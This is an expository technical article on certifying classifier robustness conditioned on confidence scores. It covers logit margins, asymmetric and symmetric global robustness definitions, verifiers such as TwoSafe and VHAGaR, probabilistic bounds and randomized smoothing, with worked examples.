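# Conditioning robustness guarantees on a classifier's confidence score

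## What it means to condition a robustness guarantee on confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign an image to the digit it depicts, or a loan application to "good" or "bad" credit risk. Small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can change the class that a modern classifier assigns. Every classifier that uses more than one class has some inputs at which an arbitrarily small change is enough, so a robustness guarantee can't cover all inputs. One option is to guarantee robustness only for predictions whose confidence score, a number the classifier already produces, reaches a threshold.

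### Scores, perturbations and radii

A neural network classifier computes one real number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the softmax outputs are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The confidence score, written conf(x) for an input x, is the largest of these outputs, here 0.936.

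Some researchers instead use the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, which is 3 in this example. Kabaha and Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a network's confidence as a gap of this kind. With two classes and a margin of m, the score is 1/(1 + e^−m), and with more classes it is at most that value. So a score of at least κ implies a margin of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.90 and about 4.6 for κ = 0.99.

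An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a set distance, that alters the predicted class. For images, the distance is often the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any single pixel. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, point out that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the worst case.

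The robustness radius of an input x, written rob(x), is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Any perturbation smaller than rob(x) leaves the predicted class unchanged. A guarantee sets a required radius ρ, and an input is fragile if its own radius is smaller than ρ. Finding an input's radius requires a robustness oracle, which may be an attack or a formal verifier. An attack gives an upper bound on the radius when it finds a perturbed input with a different predicted class, and a verifier can give a lower bound by proving that no such input exists within some distance.

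A classifier is locally robust at an input if the radius there is at least ρ, and globally robust if this holds at every input. Proving local robustness at ten thousand test images does not guarantee robustness at a new image.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Suppose every input had a robustness radius greater than some positive ρ. Take an input a in class A and an input b in class B, and walk from a to b through the input space in steps no longer than ρ. Each step starts at a point in class A and stays within that point's robustness radius, so it also ends in class A. Then b must be in class A, which is a contradiction. A smaller ρ only means more steps. The argument fails only for a classifier that gives every input the same class.

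Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the result for real-valued features using the straight line between two such inputs. Some point on that line has both classes arbitrarily close by, so the radius there is zero. Their example is a linear classifier with a single feature and five training examples: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The classifier gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training example, 0.7, has a radius of about 0.0054, so anyone who tested only the training data with a smaller ρ would find nothing wrong.

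Any input closer to the boundary than ρ is also fragile, so the fragile inputs form a band extending ρ to either side. In the one-feature example, a required radius of 0.05 makes everything between roughly 0.645 and 0.745 fragile, including the training example at 0.7.

The argument needs a connected input space, one in which a path joins any two inputs. If the possible inputs formed groups more than ρ apart, a classifier could give each group its own class and be robust at every input. Izza and Marques-Silva show that the impossibility also holds for discrete features once the permitted perturbation is large enough to change the value of one feature.

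Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That is right for claims about every conceivable input, but their proof establishes only that fragile inputs exist. How often they occur in practice depends on where the inputs come from, and they may be very rare if the classifier's boundaries run through regions that real data seldom reach. Izza and Marques-Silva accept that sampling-based methods can give probabilistic guarantees, provided that the assumed distribution of inputs matches the real one.

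### How a threshold removes the problem region

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made global robustness attainable by letting the classifier abstain. Their networks have an extra output that marks a margin between the classes, and robustness requires only that no two inputs within the permitted distance receive different real classes. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the confidence score for a similar purpose. They define a classifier as globally robust if no permitted perturbation changes the class of any input whose score exceeds κ (other variants also take account of the score after the perturbation). The definition does not require robustness for inputs below the threshold.

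On a decision boundary, two classes tie for the largest logit, so neither can have a softmax output above 0.5, and any confidence threshold κ above 0.5 excludes the boundary. The threshold can also exclude a band around the boundary, as in a small example adapted from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026). The input is a single number x, and the two logits are x and 0. The boundary is at zero, and an input's robustness radius is its distance from zero. The confidence score reaches 0.75 at a distance of ln 3, about 1.10. With κ = 0.75, every accepted input therefore has a radius of at least ln 3, although the classifier is not robust at every input.

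Multiplying the first logit by 100 leaves every assigned class and every radius unchanged, but the score now reaches 0.75 at a distance of only 0.011 from the boundary, so nearly all of the band that the threshold had excluded now passes it. A threshold above one half always removes the boundary, but whether it removes every input within ρ of the boundary depends on how steeply the logits rise there.

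When the steepness has a known limit, one can compute a radius directly from the score. Let L be a number such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d moves the vector of logits by at most L times d. Brau and colleagues show that the radius is then at least the logit margin divided by √2 · L. A score of 0.99 means a margin of at least 4.6, which guarantees a radius of about 3.2 if L is 1 and about 0.003 if L is 1,000. Ordinary training does not control L, and the quick way of estimating it, multiplying the limits of the individual layers, usually gives a number too large to be useful. For most networks, one therefore has to test whether confident predictions are robust.

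For small networks, a verifier can prove whether a counterexample exists at a given confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues trained a network of at most 50 neurons on the German Credit data, which labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. Their verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved that none exist above 0.75, even for the larger perturbations they tried.

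### The conditional failure rate

Proofs that cover every accepted input remain expensive. The method that Athavale and colleagues published in 2026 handles layers of 500 neurons, which is a large advance on the 15 neurons of the earlier verifier but still far from the networks that people use for photographs. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, relax the demand from every accepted input to nearly every one. They bound the probability

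Pr( rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ ),

where X is an input drawn at random from the distribution that the classifier will face, and the vertical bar means "given that". This is the conditional failure rate: among accepted inputs, the share that is fragile. By the definition of conditional probability it equals

Pr( rob(X) < ρ and conf(X) ≥ κ ) / Pr( conf(X) ≥ κ ).

The numerator is the joint probability that an input is both accepted and fragile, and the denominator is the acceptance rate.

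An invented example with 1,000 inputs and κ = 0.90 keeps these quantities apart.

| | Fragile | Robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score at least 0.90) | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Rejected (score below 0.90) | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The conditional failure rate is 16 out of 800, or 2%. The joint probability is 16 out of 1,000, or 1.6%. The overall rate of fragile inputs is 106 out of 1,000, or 10.6%. The threshold is useful here because it rejects 90 of the 106 fragile inputs, although it also rejects 110 robust ones. One cannot tell from the overall rate alone whether the threshold is useful.

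The joint probability can never exceed the conditional failure rate, and the two are close in the table only because the classifier accepts most inputs. If a much higher threshold left just 10 accepted inputs, all of them fragile, the joint probability would appear to improve, falling from 1.6% to 1%, while the conditional failure rate would rise to 100%. Blohm and colleagues note that if no input ever reaches κ, the joint probability is zero regardless of how fragile the classifier is. They therefore pair their bound on the joint probability with a lower bound on the acceptance rate. In their experiments with attacks as the oracle, they set the joint bound at 0.0001 and the minimum acceptance rate at 0.01, which limits the conditional failure rate to 1%. With a minimum acceptance rate of 80%, the same joint bound would limit it to 0.0125%.

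A bound on the joint probability is still useful to an operator who cares about the total number of failures across all traffic. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace a slow robustness certificate with a fast test, the simplest example being a threshold on the top score. They limit the share of all inputs that the test approves even though a perturbation has flipped the prediction. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the limit was 5% and the test approved about 56% of the images. If failures reached that limit, they would make up roughly 9% of the approved images, and a user who sees only approved predictions would want to know this larger figure.

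The fragility rate at one exact score is another quantity, which the table does not contain. The condition conf(X) ≥ κ pools all inputs with scores at or above the threshold. Suppose 10 of the 100 accepted inputs with scores from 0.90 to 0.95 are fragile, as are 4 of the 200 from 0.95 to 0.99 and 2 of the 500 from 0.99 upwards. The pooled rate over all 800 is still 2%, but the rate is 10% in the lowest group and 0.4% in the highest. A prediction with a score of 0.91 is thus much more likely to be fragile than the pooled rate suggests. The guarantee describes accepted inputs as a group, so it should not be read as the risk at any single score.

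### Two meanings of "confidence"

A second sample of a thousand inputs from the same source may well contain 11 or 22 fragile inputs among those accepted, instead of 16. The true conditional failure rate is unknown, and a bound computed from a sample can be false if the sample contains too few fragile inputs. The statistical confidence level, 1 − δ, is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the procedure yields a true bound. Blohm and colleagues set δ at 0.01, so if many people followed their procedure, each with a fresh sample, at most about one in a hundred should get a false bound.

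The confidence score and the statistical confidence are different quantities. For example, a guarantee might be that, with 99% statistical confidence, fewer than 1% of the inputs that score at least 0.90 are fragile. The 0.90 is a cut-off on the score the network computes for each input. The 1% describes the classifier together with the source of its inputs, and the 99% describes the sampling procedure. Retraining the network can change its scores without making the sample more reliable, while a larger sample can support a higher statistical confidence with the same scores. The 99% also does not apply to individual predictions, so the guarantee does not mean that an image with a score of 0.93 is robust with 99% probability.

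### What calibration means

Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but they can be read that way only if the classifier is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, treat the score as a "probability of correctness" and add that no classifier is perfectly calibrated in practice. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes calibration of all the softmax outputs from calibration of the largest alone, and a threshold on the confidence score involves only the largest.

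The word "calibration" has a second use that can mislead. Zargarbashi and colleagues tune their low-compute test on a "calibration set" of held-out inputs without labels, so the tuning does not depend on whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

Calibration in the sense of Guo and colleagues compares predictions with true labels on inputs as they arrive. The robustness radius compares predictions with other predictions on nearby inputs, so it needs no labels. Neither correctness nor robustness implies the other. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) first calibrates its classifiers, so that the errors it finds are not a by-product of poor calibration, and then uses the distance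 to an adversarial example as a separate signal.

The definition of calibration doesn't involve perturbations, so a calibrated score of 0.99 doesn't determine how far an input can move before the prediction changes. For example, of the one-number classifiers from earlier, the one with logits x and 0 is perfectly calibrated on a data source where an input x belongs to the first class with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). The one with logits 100x and 0 is perfectly calibrated on a different source, where that probability is 1/(1 + e^−100x). In both cases, 99% of the predictions with a score of 0.99 are correct, but the robustness radius at that score is about 4.6 for the first classifier and 0.046 for the second.

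## Choosing the statement to certify

A classifier's confidence score does not determine how far an input can be perturbed before the prediction changes, so a guarantee about confident predictions needs its own proof or test, and one first has to decide what to claim. Researchers have stated the claim for every possible input, for a chosen input, and for a random one. Some versions apply the confidence threshold to the perturbed input as well as the original, and some allow a few exceptions. These choices determine how large a network one can check and what an attacker can still do to a system that meets the guarantee.

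### No change of class from a confident input

The strictest version is the 2024 definition of Athavale and colleagues. For every pair of inputs x and x′ within ρ of each other,

if conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

The score of x′ does not matter. The definition is called asymmetric because the threshold applies to only one of the two inputs.

The definition covers all pairs, so either input can be the original. Suppose an operator receives an already perturbed image that scores above κ. If we take this image as x, the definition implies that the unperturbed image has the same class, whatever its own score. So no perturbation within ρ can have changed a prediction that the system accepts. The asymmetric definition is therefore the natural choice for a system that acts on accepted predictions without further review.

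Proving that a network satisfies the definition is hard because a violation involves two inputs, whereas most verifiers analyze a single run of a network. Athavale and colleagues therefore combine two copies of the network into one larger network that takes both x and x′ as input. They then run an existing verifier, Marabou, separately for each class. Marabou searches for a pair x and x′ within ρ of each other for which the first copy's score exceeds κ and the two copies predict different classes. If no such pair exists, the definition holds. Otherwise, Marabou returns a counterexample.

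Marabou handles only functions made of straight segments, which rules out the exponentials in the softmax. Athavale and colleagues therefore approximate the score. The softmax output for a class equals 1/(1 + e^−t), where t is the logit of that class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. With n classes, that logarithm lies between the largest of the other logits and the same number plus ln(n − 1). They use the upper end of this range and replace the curve 1/(1 + e^−t) with 35 straight segments. The approximate score never exceeds the true one, and it falls short by at most

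(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small allowance for the segments. The expression is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten.

To certify a threshold κ, one runs the verifier at κ minus this error. The soundness proof also requires the approximate score to be above 0.5. Only one softmax output can exceed 0.5, so if an underestimate of a class's score exceeds 0.5, the real network must predict that class. With five classes, the lowest threshold that meets this condition is about 0.83. With ten classes, no threshold is usable, because even κ = 1 would mean running the verifier at 0.5. Athavale and colleagues give the practical limit as two to five classes.

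The error can also leave a range of thresholds undecided. One of their networks predicts reoffending in three classes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They tested it for fairness with the same definition, but paired defendants who differ in ethnicity and are otherwise similar. The verifier took nearly three hours to prove that no violation exists above a confidence of 0.999, and it found a counterexample whose true score was 0.969. It did not determine whether violations exist between those two values.

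With two classes, the only remaining error is the allowance for the segments. The German Credit network, which needed a threshold of 0.75, has two classes, as do the networks that predict income and bar-exam results. The verifier proved the income and bar-exam networks robust at thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. A classifier that gives nearly every input the same class would also pass easily, so it is worth checking that the accepted inputs include every class.

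### Agreement only between confident inputs

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that the asymmetric definition is stricter than many applications need. In their example, a classifier labels an image "dog" with a score of 0.95, and a change to a few pixels turns the label into "cat" with a score of 0.60. If the system rejects everything below 0.80, nobody acts on the second label, yet the pair violates the asymmetric definition. Their symmetric definition requires agreement only when both inputs are confident:

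if conf(x) > κ and conf(x′) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

By Lemma 3.2 of their paper, a network that meets the asymmetric definition at κ also meets the symmetric one at κ and at every higher threshold, for the same ρ, because the extra condition only removes pairs. The converse fails for thresholds above 0.5. The earlier classifier with logits x and 0 is a counterexample at κ = 0.75. Its accepted inputs lie at least 1.10 from the boundary, so two with different classes are at least 2.20 apart, and the symmetric definition holds for ρ = 1.5. The asymmetric definition fails because moving the accepted input 1.1 to −0.4 changes its class.

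The symmetric definition tolerates twice the perturbation in this example, and it tolerates at least twice as much whenever the midpoint between two inputs is also a possible input. Suppose a network meets the asymmetric definition for ρ, and two accepted inputs with different classes are within 2ρ of each other. Their midpoint would be within ρ of both, so it would need to have both classes, which is impossible. The network therefore meets the symmetric definition for 2ρ at the same threshold. The midpoint condition holds for pixel intensities but not for categorical features.

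The symmetric definition gives up two protections. First, it allows a perturbation to push an accepted input below the threshold, so an attacker can force a rejection. Second, it allows a perturbation to push a rejected input above the threshold. For example, an input that scores 0.60 for one class may score 0.95 for another after a small change, and the definition excludes this pair because one of the scores is low. A slightly altered loan application could then get an automatic approval when the original would have gone to a human reviewer. The symmetric definition suits systems that have a fallback for rejected inputs and face disturbances such as sensor noise. The asymmetric definition is safer if someone stands to gain by getting a doubtful input accepted.

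TwoSafe, the tool Athavale and colleagues built for both definitions, works with whole regions of inputs. It describes a region by a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount, then computes a region that contains every output the network could produce. It does this for both copies of the network and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them at each layer. In a small example where both copies receive identical inputs, bounding each copy separately allows a neuron's values to differ by as much as 1, while the bound on the difference is exactly zero. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, TwoSafe splits the region in two and tries again.

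TwoSafe also treats the softmax differently, replacing the condition on the score with a requirement that the logit margin be at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Every accepted input meets this requirement, but with more than two classes, some rejected inputs do too. Including them can make a proof harder to find but never makes it wrong, and TwoSafe does not need to lower the threshold first.

The table gives the lowest tested threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. The bar-exam network was tested only at 0.6, and the others at values from 0.6 to 0.99.

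| Network | Hidden neurons | ρ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-exam results | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from sensors | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from sensors | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Below these thresholds, TwoSafe usually ran out of time or memory, which leaves the question open. The exception is the activity network at ρ = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, where TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric definition. By Lemma 3.2, the asymmetric definition fails there too, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking it directly.

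All but the first of these networks have far more than the 15 neurons the earlier verifier handled, but size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The proofs for the 500-neuron network took seconds, while some for the 300-neuron network, which has six hidden layers, took almost two hours. The larger network was also trained with a penalty on its weights that tends to make verification easier. The perturbations are also small. For the activity network, 0.01 is one two-hundredth of each sensor's range.

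A network whose confidence never reaches κ satisfies both definitions at κ even if it isn't robust. TwoSafe therefore searches for an input that reaches the threshold. It found one for every network except the collision-avoidance network, so the proofs for that network may cover no inputs.

### A threshold on the logit margin

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* puts the threshold on the logit margin. For a given class and perturbation, Kabaha and Cohen look for the smallest margin at or above which the perturbation cannot change the class. They also define a targeted version that rules out only changes to a particular class, for an operator who can accept a dog labelled as a cat but not as a truck. Their perturbations include small changes to every pixel, changes in brightness or contrast, rotations, shifts, and black squares that hide part of the image.

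The verifier VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as an optimisation problem and bounds the required margin from above and below. Any input whose classification a perturbation can still flip gives a lower bound, and an attack finds good examples early. The solver proves upper bounds, so the search can stop at any time and still give a valid interval.

Working with margins avoids approximating the softmax, and the result can be converted to scores. For example, a proof for inputs with margins of at least 3 also covers every input with a score of at least 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 0.953.

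In practice, the required margin can be so large that a threshold on the score is useless. The biggest network Kabaha and Cohen tested has 2,077 neurons and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its largest possible margin is about 147. If every pixel may change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the required margin is about 25% of that maximum, or roughly 37. The corresponding score differs from 1 by only about 10^−16, so single-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1. An operator would have to set the threshold on the margin instead.

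Real inputs may also never reach the required margin. For the same network, the highest margin of any image in the dataset is 42% of the maximum. A guarantee against a black square of five by five pixels requires only 2% if the square is in the corner and about 18% if it is at the centre. A guarantee against a rotation of 10 degrees requires 79%, and one against shifts of one to three pixels requires 99%. The guarantees for rotations and shifts therefore hold, but they cover no image in the dataset. These percentages are averages over pairs of an original class and a target class, so ruling out a change to any class would usually require a higher margin.

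The margins are high partly because VHAGaR covers every possible arrangement of pixels, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Cohen also tried the central black square on 70,000 images from the dataset. The highest margin at which the square changed the class was 5% of the maximum, compared with at least 18% over all possible inputs. A much lower threshold would have been enough for those images, but not for a proof about all inputs.

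### Checking one input at a time

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold in a local check. Every input within ρ of a chosen input must either keep the original class or score below κ. In one example, a network labels a photograph "horse" with a score of 0.86. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 can change the label to "deer", but only with a score of 0.24. The photograph would fail an ordinary local check, but it passes the relaxed check at κ = 0.80 because no perturbation of that size produces another class with a score of 0.80 or more.

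If the chosen input itself scores above κ, the check is essentially the symmetric definition with one of the two inputs fixed. This makes the problem much smaller, since the verifier needs only one copy of the network and a small region around one input. Afzal and colleagues add a few layers to the end of the network that reduce the condition to a test on a single number. This allows existing verifiers to run unmodified, including αβ-CROWN, which ranked first in the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024. Their 8,870 test cases include traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, and the largest network has 138 million parameters.

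Replacing the score with the logit margin that TwoSafe uses keeps a completed proof sound, but a reported counterexample may score below the confidence threshold κ. With ten classes and κ = 0.80, the resulting bound allows a counterexample with a score as low as 0.31, so it is worth running the network on each one to check its actual score.

The relaxed check also allows the score to fall when the class stays the same. In another of their examples, a perturbation lowers the score of a ship image from 0.96 to 0.22 while the label remains "ship". A system with a threshold of 0.80 would accept the original image and reject the perturbed one. If forced rejections are a serious problem, one can use their stricter variant, which also requires the score to stay above a chosen level.

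Local checks fit cases where a limited set of inputs matters, such as the reference images for an acceptance test. They give no guarantee for any other input.

### Allowing rare failures

Blohm and colleagues keep the claim about inputs in general but allow exceptions. A classifier meets their definition if its conditional failure rate does not exceed a chosen limit. The robustness radius does not depend on the score after the perturbation, so their definition is close to the asymmetric one with a small share of failures allowed. These failures can occur at any accepted score, including the highest.

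To check the claim, one draws inputs from the distribution, runs a robustness oracle on the accepted ones, and uses a sampling theorem to turn the results into a bound. This doesn't require searching the whole input space or building a second copy of the network, so the network's size affects only the oracle step. A formal verifier can serve as the oracle for networks of the size that Afzal and colleagues tested. An attack can handle larger ones, but failing to find a perturbation does not prove that none exists. Noise images no longer raise the threshold unless the distribution contains them.

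The probabilistic version loses one strength of the asymmetric definition, which allows either input of a pair to be the original. The conditional failure rate counts only inputs that score at least κ before any attack, so it does not cover inputs that a perturbation raises from below κ to above it.

One could relax the symmetric definition in the same way, by counting an accepted input as a failure only if some perturbation gives it another class with a score of at least κ. Afzal and colleagues' relaxed check would then serve as the oracle. This would suit an operator who already sends low-scoring inputs to a reviewer and does not want to count harmless changes as failures.

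### The failure rate at a single score

The conditional failure rate is an average over all accepted scores, so it can be low even when the rate at uncommon scores is high, as in the earlier example of a prediction that scores 0.91. The fewer accepted inputs a band of scores contains, the higher its failure rate can be. With a limit of 1%, a band that contains 5% of the accepted inputs can have a failure rate of up to 20% if there are no failures elsewhere. In a band that contains 1% or less, every input could be fragile. A single exact score may have almost no inputs, so the average places no limit on the rate there.

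Limiting the average failure rate still ensures that at most a tenth of accepted inputs have scores where the failure rate is ten times the limit or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average over the limit. If the failure rate also never rises as the score rises, the rate at the median accepted score is at most twice the limit, because the half of accepted inputs with lower scores must fail at least as often. Even this assumption gives no useful bound near κ, where the failure rate would be highest. An operator who needs a figure for scores from 0.90 to 0.95 has to bound the failure rate in that band separately, using enough sampled inputs from within it.

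For the same reason, a limit on the failure rate certified at one threshold may not hold at a higher one. Suppose the guarantee allows at most 1% of accepted inputs to be fragile at κ = 0.90, and the classifier accepts 800 of every 1,000 inputs. Up to 8 of those 800 can then be fragile. If all 8 are among the 500 that score at least 0.99, the failure rate at a threshold of 0.99 is 1.6%, which is above the limit. The asymmetric and symmetric definitions allow no exceptions among the pairs they cover, so a proof at 0.90 also holds at 0.99.

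### Comparing the statements

The network sizes below come from different experiments, so they are not directly comparable. For example, VHAGaR had three hours per problem on a server with 2 terabytes of memory, while TwoSafe had two hours and 32 gigabytes.

| Statement | Inputs covered | Failures permitted | Network size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Every possible input that scores above κ | None within ρ | 500 neurons |
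| Symmetric | Every pair within ρ in which both inputs score above κ | Any change of class in which either input scores κ or less | 500 neurons |
| Margin-based | Every possible input of a given class whose logit margin reaches the bound | None for the chosen perturbation | 2,077 neurons |
| Local, ignoring low scores | Perturbations of one chosen input | Changes to another class with a score below κ | 138 million parameters |
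| Probabilistic | Inputs from the expected distribution that score at least κ | A limited share, at any accepted score | Set by the robustness oracle |

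## Checking that the score separates robust inputs from fragile ones

A threshold on the confidence score helps only if the inputs it accepts are fragile less often than those it rejects. For some classifiers this can be proved, because the score gives a lower bound on the robustness radius. Most networks have no such proof, so one has to check on held-out inputs whether confident predictions are more robust than the rest.

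### From a score to a radius

The proof starts from the earlier fact that a score of at least κ implies a logit margin m of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This holds because the softmax denominator contains the exponentials of the two largest logits, plus a positive term for every other class, so the score cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^−m). (If the classifier divides its logits by a temperature T before the softmax, the lower limit on the margin gains a factor of T.)

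Turning the margin into a radius requires a Lipschitz constant. Here, this is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the difference between any two logits by at most L times d. For the class to change, another logit has to catch up with the largest one, and it starts at least m behind. The input therefore has to move by at least m/L, which gives

rob(x) ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ)) / L.

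With κ = 0.99 and L = 10, the margin is at least 4.6 and the radius at least 0.46.

This L limits the difference between two logits, whereas the constant in the earlier formula with √2 limits the whole vector of logits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves the step that connects them. For the class to change, the top logit's fall and another logit's rise must total at least m, and that total is at most √2 times the length of the vector of all logit changes. The factor √2 can't be made smaller, because the total equals this bound when one logit falls as far as another rises and the rest don't change.

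Solving the formula for the threshold gives κ = 1/(1 + e^(−Lρ)), where ρ is the required radius. For ρ = 0.5, κ is 0.62 if L is 1 and 0.993 if L is 10. If L is 100, the score has to lie within 2 × 10^−22 of 1, and standard double-precision arithmetic rounds such a score to exactly 1.

With many classes, a threshold on the score also rejects inputs that the margin would certify. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, the margin is 4.6, and the other 999 logits tie. The input's score is then only 0.09, yet its certified radius is the same as that of a two-class input that scores 0.99. When L is known, it is therefore better to put the threshold on the margin.

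### Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

The abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues carry out this calculation as part of every prediction. Let K_i be the most that the logit of class i can change per unit of distance. If the network predicts class j, then within a distance ρ the logit of j can fall by at most K_j·ρ, and the logit z_i of a rival class can rise by at most K_i·ρ. The network has an extra logit for abstaining, equal to the largest value of

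z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ρ

among the rivals. If this exceeds the logit of class j, the network abstains. Otherwise no rival can catch up within ρ, so the input is robust.

If the logits are 4, 1 and 0 and every K_i equals 1, then for ρ = 1 the abstention logit is 1 + 2 = 3, so the network predicts the first class. For ρ = 2, it is 5, so the network abstains. The decision changes at ρ = 1.5, half the margin of 3. When all classes have the same constant K, the test is a threshold of 2Kρ on the logit margin.

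Leino and colleagues obtain the constants by multiplying each layer's limit, and they train the network to keep this product small. The training labels never include the abstention class, so the usual loss penalizes the network whenever it abstains. Making the logits no steeper than necessary can avoid this penalty. After training, the constants stay fixed, and certifying a prediction takes no more computation than making it.

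On the MNIST digits, 63% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Ordinary networks classify about 99% of these digits correctly, so far fewer images pass when a guarantee at such a large radius is also required. Some of the loss may come from loose constants. Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) that multiplying the layers' limits can lead a network to reject more inputs than necessary.

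In principle, a single constant for the whole input space can certify the same inputs as local constants, each of which applies only near one input. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network's local constants are small enough to certify every input in a finite set, then another classifier makes the same predictions on that set and can certify all of it with one global constant. The proof constructs this classifier directly from the inputs, and training may not find a similar one.

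### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a radius for networks of any size, but it changes the classifier. One picks a noise level σ, adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to every coordinate of the input, and runs the original network on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the network returns most often. Let p be the probability of that class under the noise. If p exceeds one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

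σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. The radius is 1.28σ for p = 0.9, 2.33σ for p = 0.99 and 3.09σ for p = 0.999.

The formula is exact when the original network has a flat decision boundary. An input at distance r from a flat boundary stays on its own side with probability Φ(r/σ), and solving for r gives the radius. For any other boundary the formula is a lower bound, because moving an input by d can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. Φ⁻¹(p) therefore works like a margin with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which is known without analyzing the network. The probability p replaces the softmax output as the confidence score. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

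Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from noisy copies, and the number of copies limits the radius. If the true p were below α^(1/n), the chance that all n copies receive the same class would be less than α. When all n copies do receive the same class, α^(1/n) is therefore the highest lower bound on p that one can claim with an error probability of α. The table uses α = 0.001.

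| Noisy copies | Highest lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the previous increase did. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, however stable the prediction is.

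A larger σ raises the cap, but heavier noise also makes the network wrong more often. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the best noise level differs widely between images, so no single σ works well at both small and large radii. They train a second network to choose σ for each input. The standard proof assumes the same σ everywhere, but they show that σ only has to be constant within the certified distance. They therefore smooth the second network too, which certifies a distance within which its choice of σ stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified distances, and the two error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. The relative improvement over earlier methods with varying noise was 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at 0.75.

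The other obstacle is computation. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) put the compute needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. They instead train a surrogate network that predicts the smoothed probability p from the clean input in a single pass. On a held-out sample, they compare its prediction q with a lower bound on p computed from actual noisy copies, and choose an offset large enough to cover the surrogate's overestimate on most inputs. The radius for a new input is then σ·Φ⁻¹(q − offset). If q is 0.97 and the offset is 0.04, the radius is about 1.48σ. Across their benchmarks, the share of images classified correctly and certified came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the surrogate saved as much compute as its training had used after about 100,000 predictions.

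Since q cannot exceed 1, an offset of 0.04 limits the radius to 1.75σ. The error probability is an average over all inputs. If it is 5% and only a tenth of inputs reach the required radius, up to half of those could have a false certificate. The joint probability differs from the conditional failure rate in the same way.

### Networks without a usable constant

Most networks in use have neither a small Lipschitz constant L nor a smoothed version. Multiplying the logits by 100, as with the earlier one-number classifiers, raises the scores without moving the boundary. It multiplies both m and L by 100, so the certified radius m/L stays the same. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which scale the network uses, and so cannot infer a radius from it.

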